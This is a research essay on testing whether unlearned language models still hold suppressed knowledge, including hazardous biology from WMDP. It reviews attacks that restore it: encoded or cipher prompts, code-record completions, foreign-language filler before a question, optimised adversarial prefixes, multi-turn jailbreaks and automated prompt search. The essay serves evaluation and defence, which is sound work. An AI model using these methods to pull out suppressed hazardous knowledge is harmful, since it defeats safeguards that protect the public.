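The results for Llama 3 suggest that much of the effect of gradient ascent and NPO belongs in the first row. A model normally has to know a word to spell it, and Llama 3 could still spell most of the answers it could spell before unlearning. Skow and colleagues' translation experiments are consistent with this, since more of the knowledge remained when the answer changed language along with the question. But spelling is common in ordinary text, and a model may have learned it through connections it does not use for ciphers.

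Encoding also adds errors. If a model enciphers each of the 18 characters in "Historical Fiction" correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets the whole answer right 40% of the time. At 99% per character, it succeeds 83% of the time. Base64 is likely to be harder for small models, and most models in *Base64Bench* were worse at encoding than at decoding. Mistral's trouble with plain spelling suggests that a test of base64 answers on a 7B model would mostly measure whether the model can write base64.

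A capable model may avoid such errors by drafting the answer in plain text and then converting it. But the draft consists of the tokens that unlearning made unlikely, so the suppression would still apply. An encoded reply can get around token-level suppression only if the model encodes the answer as it writes, without drafting it first. Reasoning models may write a hidden draft anyway.

### Leaving a value out of code or data

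People can also ask for a fact by giving the model an unfinished piece of code or a record with a missing value. These four fragments all call for Carmen Montenegro's genre:

| Form | Text for the model to continue |
|---|---|
| Python dictionary | `genres = {"Carmen Montenegro": "` |
| JSON record | `{"name": "Carmen Montenegro", "born": 1977, "genre": "` |
| Table row | `Carmen Montenegro, Chile, 1977,` |
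| Function | `def genre_of_carmen_montenegro(): return "` |

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in web pages, source code and data files, many of which contain records like these. Completing a record is the same task. A chat question instead comes inside a chat template and calls for a reply to the user, usually in full sentences, and most question-based forget sets use this format. A code fragment is therefore more like the text the model learned its facts from than like the examples used to train it to withhold them.

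Refusal tuning seems the most vulnerable to this change. "I do not know the answer" is a natural reply to a question but an odd value for a field called "genre", which almost always contains the name of a genre in the pretraining text. The model could still write "unknown" or leave the field empty, as real data files sometimes do. Łucki and colleagues found that removing the chat template weakened the suppression in a model trained with it, which is consistent with refusal tuning being vulnerable to a change of format.

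Gradient ascent and NPO should work better, since the missing value normally has the same tokens as the answer in a sentence. In ORT, they suppressed fill-in-the-blank answers about as much as answers to plain questions, or slightly more. A small gap may remain because many tokenizers include the space before a word in the word's token, so "Historical" in the middle of a sentence and "Historical" straight after a quotation mark are different tokens. Unlearning on sentences makes the first less likely and may leave the second more likely than the first.

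RMU and input filters react to the subject of a text, so they should respond to a record that names the author much as they do to a question. Code that omitted the name or encoded it in base64 would also hide the subject.

Structured data can also replace the answer with a code. A file might assign each genre a number once, such as 3 for historical fiction, and then use only the numbers in each record. The model would have to write "3", which is like choosing an option label. The multiple-choice results from ORT suggest that gradient ascent and NPO would suppress this number much less than the words "Historical Fiction", though nobody seems to have tried it.

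None of the unlearning experiments described so far reports results for completing code or data records, and the common benchmarks do not include these tasks. The benchmarks listed in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), such as TOFU, WMDP and RWKU, use short answers, multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank questions and continuations of a passage. *Cascade* (2026) asks for each of 400 TOFU facts in five ways, all in ordinary language, including paraphrases, indirect questions, partial clues and explicit requests to reconstruct the answer. The predictions above therefore rest on how the methods work and on tests of formats that are only partly similar.

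TOFU would also be poorly suited to a test with code. A model learns about TOFU's fictional authors only from question-answer pairs, so it may be unable to write the facts as a structured record even before unlearning. Facts about real people appear in many forms in pretraining text, including databases and the fact boxes of online encyclopedias. Code prompts might therefore recover more about public figures than about TOFU's fictional authors.

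### Blanks and analogies in ReLU

The format tests closest to structured data are in ReLU, a suite based on TOFU and introduced in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations* (Joshi, Saha and colleagues, 2024). The researchers turned TOFU's questions into multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank, analogy, odd-one-out and reading comprehension questions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Phi-1.5 on TOFU, applied three unlearning methods using only the original question-answer pairs, and measured performance on each format as unlearning progressed.

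The table shows results for Llama 2 unlearned with GradDiff. The score for plain questions measures overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1. The score for blanks is the average per-token probability of the missing words, and the score for multiple choice is accuracy with four options. The control is the model before it learned anything about the authors.

| Test | Never-trained control | Before unlearning | 18 steps | 24 steps | 30 steps |
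|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, forget set | 0.403 | 0.926 | 0.804 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| Plain questions, retain set | 0.397 | 0.938 | 0.911 | 0.423 | 0.164 |
| Blanks, forget set | 0.0032 | 0.0181 | 0.0174 | 0.0154 | 0.0049 |
| Multiple choice, forget set | 0.590 | 0.650 | 0.630 | 0.595 | 0.595 |

After 24 unlearning steps, the model answered plain questions about forgotten authors no better than the control did. On the blanks, however, unlearning had closed only 18% of the gap between the fine-tuned model and the control.

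As with Mistral, the loss extended to the retain set. By step 24, the model had also lost about 95% of what fine-tuning had added to its answers about the authors it was meant to remember. Much of the apparent forgetting was a general failure to answer in sentences. In one example, Joshi and colleagues asked an unlearned Llama 2 where the fictitious geologist Hina Ameen had studied, and it soon began repeating the word "love". When given most of the correct sentence, it supplied the missing words, "the University of Cambridge".

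Even before unlearning, the model gave the words missing from the blanks an average probability of only 1.8% per token, although it answered plain questions almost word for word. Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs had apparently not prepared it to fill in blanks, which supports the concern about testing code on TOFU. It also weakens the scores for the blanks, because the model could barely express the knowledge in this format even before the probability fell to 1.5%.

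Multiple choice is even less informative here. The control already scored 59%, far above the 25% expected from guessing, and learning the facts raised this by only six points. Some answers can be guessed from the question. For an author born in Kuwait City, for instance, the right option is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

The analogies come closest to a data record. Joshi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 extract an author, a relation (such as birthplace or genre) and a fact from each answer. The prompt lists several authors, each followed by a colon and a fact, and ends with a name whose fact is missing. The earlier entries show what kind of fact belongs there, much like the earlier rows of a table. But in their sample prompt the right answer already appears among the worked examples, so a model could copy it. The wrong options also belong to other relations, so if the examples all describe writing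 styles, a model can rule out "Edgar Award" without knowing anything about the author.

ReLU's reading test gives the model a passage containing all the facts it is then asked about. Unlearning should therefore make no difference, yet scores fell even for retained authors. Joshi and colleagues had designed this test to reveal suppression. A model that can no longer repeat an answer it has just read has become less able to write that answer, which is different from forgetting it.

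In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran part of ReLU on Llama 3.1 8B. Gradient ascent and GradDiff reduced the probability of the forgotten blanks to zero, but did almost the same to the retained ones. NPO left probabilities of 0.005 on the forget set and 0.017 on the retain set. Their own method teaches the model a fixed replacement for each answer and restricts the weight changes to protect other knowledge. It left 0.000014 on the forget set and 0.088 on the retain set.

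Unlearning trained on questions can thus carry over to fill-in-the-blank prompts without destroying the model's ability to fill in blanks. Ju and colleagues do not report multiple-choice results for the forget set, so it is unclear whether the forgetting also carries over to option labels. They also treat a low score on the odd-one-out puzzles as good, whereas Joshi and colleagues expected unlearning to raise the score, because a model that had forgotten one group of authors should tell the groups apart more easily.

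### Continuing a passage instead of answering a question

A code fragment is an unfinished text, so it is more like the start of a passage than a question. Zhong and colleagues compared questions with continuations in their work on DUET, an unlearning method, using the Harry Potter books as an example. They prompt a copy of the model to act as if it had never heard of the books. They then train the model to imitate the copy's scores for the most likely next tokens, using 100 questions without answers. After training, the model should behave the same way without the prompt.

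They turned questions about Harry Potter and general knowledge into passages to continue. The table gives the overlap between Llama 3.2 3B's continuations and the reference text on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Questions, forget set | Continuations, forget set | Continuations, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 32.1 | 26.5 | 65.8 |
| NPO | 21.6–30.2 | 4.8 | 50.2 |
| SimNPO | 17.6 | 31.3 | 64.7 |
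| Refusal training | 31.0 | 35.7 | 70.4 |
| DUET | 4.3 | 7.1 | 55.3 |
| DUET trained on statements | – | 1.6 | 67.2 |

SimNPO nearly halved the score on questions but did not lower it on continuations. NPO did the reverse. The range for NPO on questions covers four versions that differed in their training text and retain term. Zhong and colleagues do not specify which version they used for the continuation test. If it was trained on the books themselves, its low score would be another case of forgetting that works best in the form used in training.

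Refusal training had almost no effect on questions, so it provides little evidence about whether refusals carry over to other formats. The trained model scored higher than the original on continuations. The training probably did not bring back knowledge of Harry Potter, since the score also rose for general knowledge. The model may instead have become more likely to continue passages in the style of the reference text.

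DUET reduced the score by 87% on questions and 73% on continuations, so most of its forgetting carried over to a form it wasn't trained on. When Zhong and colleagues rewrote the training questions as statements, the reduction on continuations reached 94%, and the model kept more of its general knowledge. Because these training examples matched the test, the gain shows only that developers can cover a form they have thought of. That is less helpful against code, which can arrange the same fact in many ways.

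## How to tell recovered knowledge from guesses, hints and decoding errors

Suppose an unlearned model answers 20% of the questions in a base64 test correctly. Those correct answers may come from retained knowledge, guesses or hints in the prompt. The model may also retain the answers to other questions but get them wrong because it decoded the questions incorrectly. To separate these possibilities, a tester has to compare the score with other models' scores and with scores on other questions.

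### The base model as a ceiling

The base model's scores on the plain-text and encoded questions show how much the encoding itself lowers accuracy. If the base model answers 90% of the questions correctly in plain text but only 45% in base64, the unlearned model would probably score no more than about 45% in base64, even if unlearning had no effect. Both models need the same instructions, temperature and room to write out their decoding.

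A tester can also set the ceiling question by question, by keeping only the questions that the base model answers correctly in base64. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar filter in plain text, reporting recovery rates only for prompts that the model answered correctly before unlearning. Some of the correct base64 answers would be lucky guesses, so the tester still needs a control for guessing.

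### A never-trained control as a floor

The never-trained control's score on the same encoded questions shows how often guessing works. This rate can be well above random chance. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. These models scored about 40% on WMDP's four-option biology questions, compared with 53% for a model trained on unfiltered data. The filter may have missed some relevant documents, but the answers are also easy to guess. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three larger models scored 50% to 55% when they saw only the options.

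O'Brien and colleagues then removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone. The filtered models scored 34% to 35% on the rest. They scored 24% to 27% on a version that presents each answer separately, so a model cannot compare the options.

WMDP and RWKU have no control model that was never trained on the tested facts, but a tester can partly make up for this by asking the unlearned model about facts that no model has seen. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small models invented facts and used other invented facts of the same type as the controls. They also retrained their never-trained reference model several times and found that its likelihood for a given fact could differ by a factor of about 2.5 between runs. A small gap between an unlearned model and a single control model may therefore be noise.

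The comparison also has to include wordings that weren't used in training. Some of Yang and Yeung's unlearned models closely matched the reference on the training wordings, but on new wordings they gave the forgotten facts about 17 times the likelihood expected for facts they had never learned. A control tested only in plain text could likewise miss knowledge that encoded questions bring out.

### Encoded questions about the retain set

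Unlearning can damage a model's ability to read or write an encoding, as it damaged Mistral's ability to spell out answers. The tester can check for this by asking the unlearned model encoded questions about the retain set. These questions should be about as long as the forget-set questions and contain equally unusual names, because rare names are the hardest part to decode. The tester should also ask the same questions in plain text, to find out whether the model has lost the facts or its ability to use the encoding.

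The same check helps when scores rise. In 2026, a researcher fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems to see whether their biology knowledge would return. The GradDiff version's accuracy rose from 26% to 54% on WMDP's biology questions, but it also rose from 25% to 55% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. The model had probably regained a general ability to answer questions, so its higher biology score does not show how much of unlearning's effect was specific to biology.

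### Hints in the prompt

A prompt can contain the answer without the tester noticing, especially if it includes worked examples of the cipher. A program should decode the whole prompt and search it for the answer and its common variants. Taking the examples from unrelated text is also safer. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's authors, and its accuracy improved on questions about other authors it had never seen. The questions evidently share patterns that the model learned, and a model might also learn them from examples in a prompt.

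Prompts written by a language model need more care because they can give away the answer. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tried PAIR, a method in which one model writes and refines prompts to draw information out of another. Some prompts stated the answer outright, which they fixed by checking whether the reply merely repeated it. Others gave indirect clues, and they found no reliable fix for those and dropped the method. In an invented example, a prompt might say that Carmen Montenegro spends her days in archives reading about old wars. A text search for "historical fiction" would miss this clue, but a control model never trained on facts about her would guess the genre more often when given the prompt. REBEL, a later search method, shows its prompt-writing model the hidden answer.

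Even a meaningless string might carry information. Feng and colleagues examined the adversarial prefix that Łucki and colleagues used to raise the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9%. The prefix had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could hold up to 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Specifying the right option for 55% of nearly 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle the prefix could have encoded all the answers the model got right.

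A prefix with room for the answers does not necessarily contain them. The search used fewer than ten questions, and it is unclear how answers to the others could have got into the prefix. Feng and colleagues therefore tried to create a prefix that did contain answers. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the test questions until it had memorised them, used that copy to search for a prefix, and gave the prefix to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although it had never gone through unlearning. The prefix may have supplied facts, or it may have made the model better at picking options. Either way, a higher score under an optimised prefix is not by itself evidence of hidden knowledge. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add.

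Base64 is a fixed encoding with no adjustable settings, so it adds no information about the answers. A cipher's key can hold information, at most 4.6 bits (log₂ 25) for a shift cipher and about 88 bits for a substitution cipher. But if the tester picks the key without looking at the results and uses it for every question, it carries no information about the answers. If the tester instead chooses the best of six formats separately for each question, each choice can carry 2.6 bits (log₂ 6), which is more than the two bits needed to name one of four options.

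### Normalised recovery

The ceiling and the floor turn a raw score into a measure of recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{unlearned} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The scores for the unlearned model, the never-trained control and the base model all come from the same encoded questions. The result is 0 if the unlearned model does no better than the control and 1 if it does as well as the base model. Skow and colleagues' residual access has the same form but uses likelihoods instead of correct answers.

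The formula follows from a simple model of guessing. Suppose a model answers a share k of the questions from memory and guesses the rest, with success rate f. Its score s is then k + (1 − k)f, which gives

$$k = \frac{s - f}{1 - f}$$

Dividing the unlearned model's k by the base model's k cancels 1 − f and leaves the formula for recovery.

In an invented example, the unlearned model answers 20% of the base64 questions correctly, the base model 45% and the never-trained control 3%. Recovery is (20 − 3) / (45 − 3), or about 40%, which means the unlearned model still gives about two fifths of the answers that the base model could give from memory in base64. Using the base model's plain-text score of 90% as the ceiling would lower recovery to about 20%, because the difficulty of base64 would count as forgetting.

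An assumed floor can cause a larger error. Suppose an unlearned model scores 42% on WMDP's biology questions and its base model scores 53%. With the standard floor of 25%, recovery is 61%. If the floor is instead 40%, which is what the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored, recovery is only 15%.

Damage to decoding has the opposite effect, making recovery look smaller than it is. Suppose that in the base64 example unlearning had also halved the model's score on encoded retain-set questions, while its plain-text score on them stayed the same. The unlearned model could then reach only about 24% on the forget set even if it remembered everything (the floor of 3% plus half of the remaining 42%). Against that ceiling, its score of 20% would mean a recovery of 81%. The correction is rough because it assumes the damage affects both sets equally.

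Small tests give very uncertain results. With 400 questions, the 40% recovery in the base64 example has a 95% range of about 30% to 51%. With 40 questions, the size of TOFU's smallest forget set, the range is about 7% to 74%. The ratio also becomes unstable when the base model's score (the ceiling) is close to the control's (the floor). If the base model scores 6% and the control 3%, one more correct answer per hundred questions from the unlearned model raises recovery by 33 percentage points. The tester should then report that the model cannot read the encoding well enough for the test.

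### The cost of many attempts

A tester who tries base64, several ciphers, leetspeak and code framing gives the model many chances to guess. If each guess succeeds with probability g, and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - g)^k$$

With four options and ten attempts, the chance of guessing correctly at least once is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, so a model that knew nothing would seem to have recovered nearly every fact. Even if the chance of guessing correctly on one attempt, g, is only 3%, ten attempts produce a correct answer for 26% of the questions. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts rarely are, because a model that prefers a wrong answer tends to repeat it.

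Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this effect with a real never-trained control. They asked Llama 3.2 1B plain TOFU questions 200 times each at temperature 1 and estimated how often at least one of k replies would contain the right answer. The table gives the percentages. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO.

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
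| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| GradDiff | 26.1 | 65.3 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| Never-trained control | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |

When the number of attempts per question rose from one to 128, the share of questions the NPO model answered correctly at least once rose from 20.6% to 74.5%, but the control also reached 62% with 128 attempts. Normalised recovery for NPO rose from 31% to 47%, so repeated sampling brought out some extra knowledge, though far less than the raw increase suggests. BLUR-NPO's recovery is negative because it gave the right answer less often than a model that had never seen the facts.

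One of their examples, from another benchmark, is a question about which number will replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. A model that had not been trained on the article still guessed the answer, 669, in one of 64 replies, presumably because the new number is so close to the old one.

Testers can limit the effect of prompts that succeed by chance if they write the prompts before seeing any results, use them for every question and report the average for each form. *Cascade* follows this pattern, using the same eleven prompts for each of its 400 facts and averaging over five types of question. Testers can also refine prompts on one group of facts, then report results on held-out questions about other facts. A prompt that worked only because it happened to suit the first group will lose most of its advantage on the held-out questions.

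Some testers want the worst case, since an attacker will keep trying. Diamant and colleagues report the highest overall accuracy among three attacks. On biology questions, the best attack raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from about 25% to 28% after RMU and to 60% after SimNPO. With nearly 1,300 questions, choosing the best of three overall scores adds only a point or two by luck, which cannot explain the SimNPO result. Choosing the best of six forms separately for each question would add far more, because pure guessing would then score up to 82%. Diamant and colleagues give no scores for the base model or a never-trained control under the same attacks. The most successful attack on SimNPO was also an optimised prefix of the kind Feng and colleagues criticise.

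The never-trained control protects against luck only if it gets as many attempts as the unlearned model and the same rule for choosing among them. The number of control facts matters too. In the rank test that Yang and Yeung used, with m forgotten facts and n control facts, the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. A tester who compares K forms at the 5% level, with the usual correction for multiple tests, can therefore find an effect only if

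$$\binom{m+n}{m} \ge \frac{K}{0.05}$$

Testing six forms requires at least 120 combinations. Four forgotten facts and four control facts give only 70, so the test could not detect remembered knowledge, however much the model retained. Increasing the control facts to 16 gives 4,845 combinations. In Yang and Yeung's study, this change raised the number of models that failed the test from 0 to 498 out of 820. Control facts are easy to add because the tester only has to ask about them.

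### Scoring encoded answers

If the reply is in cipher, the scoring program should decode it before looking for the answer. A model encoding "Historical Fiction" with a shift of three may produce `Klvwrulfdo Ilfwlpq`, which decodes to "Historical Fictimn". In base64, one missing character can garble the rest of the text. If the model leaves out the fifth character of `SGlzdG9yaWNhbCBGaWN0aW9u`, everything after "His" decodes to nonsense.

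The tester has to decide in advance how many errors to accept and apply the same rule to every model. "Fiction" is still recognizable with one wrong letter, but one wrong digit turns 1947 into a different year. Letter ciphers also leave digits unchanged, so a year in an enciphered reply looks just as it would in plain text, which is the form that unlearning made less likely. The tester should count such answers separately, and do the same for plain-text replies to prompts that asked for cipher, because those replies test only the effect of encoding the question.

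ROUGE, a common score based on overlapping words, can also rate a wrong answer highly when the reference answer is long. One 13-word answer in TOFU repeats the question's details about an author born in Tel Aviv and gives the name, Moshe Ben-David, only in its last two words. A reply with the same sentence and the wrong name would match the other 11 words and score highly, although it misses the only fact that matters. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested such scores on 30 models that had learned a set of TOFU facts and 30 that had not. For a random pair with one model from each group, ROUGE ranks the model with the knowledge higher 79% of the time. TOFU's truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of true and false answers, does so 95% of the time.

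Matching only the name avoids most of this, but an answer can get only part of the name right. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' tests, the BLUR-NPO model answered "Yossi Ben-David", which they treat as successful forgetting because the first name is wrong. But the surname could be a remnant of the fact or a plausible guess for an Israeli author. The tester can check by counting how often the never-trained control also outputs "Ben-David", and should report partial matches separately from full ones.

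A judge model can handle paraphrases, but it may accept a fluent but wrong answer. The never-trained control's score includes both its lucky guesses and the judge's mistakes, so subtracting this floor corrects for the mistakes if they are equally common for both models. They may not be if one model writes fluently and the other produces gibberish, so someone should read a sample of replies from each. The judge should also see the decoded reply instead of the cipher, or its own decoding errors will affect the score.

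### Option letters and free answers

Multiple choice avoids most of these scoring problems but may exaggerate recovery. With the adversarial prefix, the RMU model chose the right letter for 53.9% of WMDP's biology questions. When Feng and colleagues had it answer in its own words, it got 26.3% right, little better than without the prefix. The two figures are not directly comparable because guessing one of four letters is far easier than guessing a free answer, so each format needs its own ceiling and floor.

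The answer format can change which unlearning method looks better. Feng and colleagues also measured how easily a short added string could get the right answer from the base Zephyr-7B model and from versions unlearned with RMU and NPO. Both methods made this slightly harder when the model only had to choose among four letters, but NPO made it easier than in the base model when the model had to write the answer out.

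Low multiple-choice scores can also mislead. RMU and SimNPO versions of Llama 3 8B both scored exactly 24.67% on Diamant and colleagues' biology questions, with several different sets of examples in the prompt. They were probably giving the same letter every time, like the models in Gu and colleagues' tests that chose an option by its position. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) checks for a related problem by comparing the answer a model writes with the option letter it gives the highest probability. A model that writes no usable answer but still favours the right letters may have kept the knowledge but lost the ability to answer in the expected format.

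The researcher who fine-tuned the six Llama 3 8B models also tried a different intervention on two of them, removing a direction linked to unlearning from their activations. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 28% to 54% for the RMU model and from 34% to 58% for a variant called ILU-RMU. Of the answers the researcher examined that had changed from wrong to right, only 40% for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU came with reasoning that supported the chosen option. In the rest, the text contradicted the choice, made no sense or gave it no support.

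This does not mean that more than half of the recovery was false, because unlearning had apparently damaged the models' ability to explain answers they knew. When the two models answered a question correctly both before and after the intervention, their reasoning supported the answer only 63% and 60% of the time. The samples were small, and the intervention changed activations instead of encoding the questions. But encoded tests that score only option letters could have the same problem, and reading a sample of free answers would reveal it.

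## What tests on unlearned models have found

No one appears to have published a test that questions unlearned models in base64 or a letter cipher. The closest is a test by Peleg and colleagues, who included leetspeak among ten kinds of altered question but reported only combined results. Other researchers have rewritten questions, translated them, put unrelated text in front of them, or had a second model search for prompts that get past the suppression. Nearly all of these prompts can be read without decoding, so they test whether suppression survives changes to the prompt other than encoding.

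In papers on unlearning, "obfuscation" can refer to prompts written in unencoded text. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025), for example, uses the word for prompts that present the question as hypothetical.

### Filler text and rewritten questions

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) set the standard that nobody should be able to recover unlearned information through retraining, reading the model's activations or any other strategy. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) adapted Doshi and Stickland's prompts for a larger test in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, which covered eight unlearning methods and three model families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3). They used Claude 3.5 Haiku to turn each of WMDP's biology questions into a conversation or a poem, remove its technical terms, translate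 it, or replace up to three terms with variables such as X and Y. In other versions, they left the question unchanged but put a passage of meaningless English, Latin or Hindi before it.

The table shows some of the results as percentages, with 25% expected from guessing. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains a model to write about a subject as someone without the knowledge would, and TAR aims to make unlearning survive later retraining. The scores are based on the option letter the model gave the highest probability, regardless of what it wrote.

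| Model | Plain | English filler | Latin filler | Hindi filler | Conversation | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, ELM | 30.2 | 35.2 | 37.8 | 55.1 | 29.8 | 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B, ELM | 28.9 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 47.2 | 30.0 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, ELM | 34.5 | 40.8 | 34.3 | 59.2 | 44.4 | 29.4 |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 30.7 | 31.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 27.7 | 27.8 | 27.6 | 28.0 | 25.3 | 27.8 |
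| Llama 3 8B, TAR | 27.8 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 28.3 |

Putting Hindi filler before an English question restored about three quarters of the accuracy that ELM had removed from Zephyr. Judged by its written answers, the unlearned model scored 57.3%, against 66.5% for the base model on plain questions. The question after the filler was in plain English and kept every technical term. When the question itself was in Hindi, the same model scored only about 29%. ELM's suppression therefore seems to depend heavily on the text before the question. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way the tokenizer splits Hindi may disrupt the suppression. The Hindi passage probably also used many more tokens than the English and Latin ones, so its length may have contributed.

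A prompt in cipher usually comes with instructions, a key or worked examples. If an ELM model answers a base64 question, the unfamiliar text around the question, rather than the question's encoding, may have weakened the suppression. A tester could check by putting unrelated base64 text in front of the plain question.

Replacing terms with variables seems to be the rewrite closest to a cipher, since the model has to put the original terms back. The prompt still contains the technical terms, though, because it first lists what each variable stands for. An RMU model that reacts to such terms should also react to this prompt, and its accuracy did not rise.

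RMU's accuracy barely changed under any of the rewrites, and TAR's rose by up to about three points. PB&J and RR also resisted the rewrites, and their general ability stayed close to that of their base models. GradDiff, TAR and two other methods resisted them too, but these models had lost some general ability, so part of their resistance may come from being worse at answering questions of any kind. The general-knowledge test had only 100 questions, which makes small losses hard to measure.

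### Answers the model did not write

Jang and colleagues compared the models' written answers with their most probable option letters and found that the two mostly agreed. They concluded that unlearning was not just hiding the answer behind a refusal or a badly formatted reply.

The RMU version of Zephyr wrote a usable answer letter for only 37% of the plain questions, and 39% of those letters were right. It wrote gibberish for the other 63%. On those questions, the most probable letter was right 25.2% of the time, about what guessing would give, so the gibberish was not hiding a preference for the right answer.

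The agreement between RMU's written answers and its answer probabilities depends partly on how unusable replies are scored. Counting them all as wrong puts RMU's written accuracy at 14.3%. Jang and colleagues credited them at the 25% rate expected from guessing, which raises the accuracy to about 30%, close to the 30.2% from the probabilities. This choice is reasonable here because the most probable letters were right about that often, but anyone comparing RMU's score with other work needs to know which scoring rule was used.

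Ordinary guessing, rather than retained knowledge, could explain the 39% score on answered questions, because the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data scored about 40% on the full set of biology questions. Testing a control model never trained on the filtered-out material on the same subset would show which explanation is right.

Jang and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct option from a model's activations. The probes failed on the RMU model but worked on the ELM model when the prompt began with Hindi filler. Jang and colleagues describe RMU as more robust "knowledge removal", but the evidence supports only robustness to these prompts, because Łucki and colleagues recovered the knowledge from an RMU model without changing its weights. The probes probably failed because RMU disturbs the activations they take as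 input.

Li, Han and colleagues reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) that human testers also drew biology knowledge out of an RMU model by adapting their questions over several turns.

### Translated questions

Gupta and colleagues found a 2.95% leak rate for translated questions, but this is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks. They counted a leak when the reply's word overlap with the reference answer, measured by ROUGE, exceeded 0.3, and they do not report translating the replies first. Without translation, a correct reply in Hindi would share almost no words with an English reference, so it would not be counted as a leak.

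The results by language fit this explanation. German questions produced leaks 10% of the time under all four methods and Spanish ones 5%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese produced none. German and Spanish share an alphabet with English, and names and book titles often look the same in all three. Chinese is a small exception at 2.5%. The results also lack a figure for the model before unlearning, which might have scored badly on the same measure.

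Option letters avoid this problem because "A" is the same in every language. In Jang and colleagues' test, the RMU version of Zephyr scored 27% to 31% in ten languages, and the ELM version mostly scored 29% to 33%. Translation therefore did not bring the knowledge back, at least for this model. But Zephyr is mainly an English model, so translation may have had little chance of doing so. Without the base model's scores in Bengali or Farsi, nobody can tell how many of these questions it could answer in those languages before unlearning. An encoded test on a model that reads base64 poorly would have the same weakness.

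### Searching through thousands of prompts

A fixed set of rewrites may miss the one prompt that works. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automated the search with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, which writes prompts and improves them from feedback. Its input is the original question, the hidden answer, an earlier prompt and that prompt's score. It has to write a quite different prompt if the score was low, and changes only details if it was high.

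The first round produces 1,500 prompts for a question. The 20 best each lead to 80 new versions, the next 12 to 50, the next eight to 40 and the last five to 40. The search stops as soon as one prompt succeeds, so the most it can use is

$$1500 + 20 \times 80 + 12 \times 50 + 8 \times 40 + 5 \times 40 = 4220$$

The tests used small models, a Llama model with 1 billion weights for TOFU's 400-question forget set and Llama 3 8B for a sample of 100 WMDP biology questions. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each approach extracted the answer. "Sampling" means drawing up to 1,000 random replies without improving the prompt. AltPO trains a model to prefer a plausible false answer, and UNDIAL trains it on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the unwanted tokens.

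| Method | TOFU: plain | TOFU: sampling | TOFU: search | Biology: plain | Biology: sampling | Biology: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.0 | 45.3 | 60.0 | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| NPO | 4.8 | 18.8 | 36.3 | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| AltPO | 1.5 | 13.3 | 30.0 | – | – | – |
| Refusal tuning | 0.5 | 3.3 | 22.0 | 32 | 66 | 93 |
| Refusal tuning with DPO | 0.0 | 4.8 | 22.0 | 28 | 58 | 69 |
| RMU | 0.3 | 1.8 | 16.5 | – | – | – |
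| GradDiff | 0.0 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 21 | 24 | 31 |
| UNDIAL | – | – | – | 26 | 51 | 85 |

The 93% on biology is much less impressive than it sounds, because a question counts as recovered if any one prompt makes the right option the most probable of the four. Ten independent random guesses per question would find the right option for about 94% of the questions. Repeated attempts are not independent, and GradDiff's score rose only from 21% to 24% over 1,000 samples, but the search is designed to move the model away from its preferred answer letter.

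The search for prompts can also reveal the answer to the unlearned model. On biology questions, the prompt-writing model is given the probability of every option and is instructed to argue against the strongest wrong option and add keywords unique to the right one. Some of the printed rewrites are different questions from the original, so if the unlearned model picks the original answer's letter, that isn't evidence that it could answer the original question.

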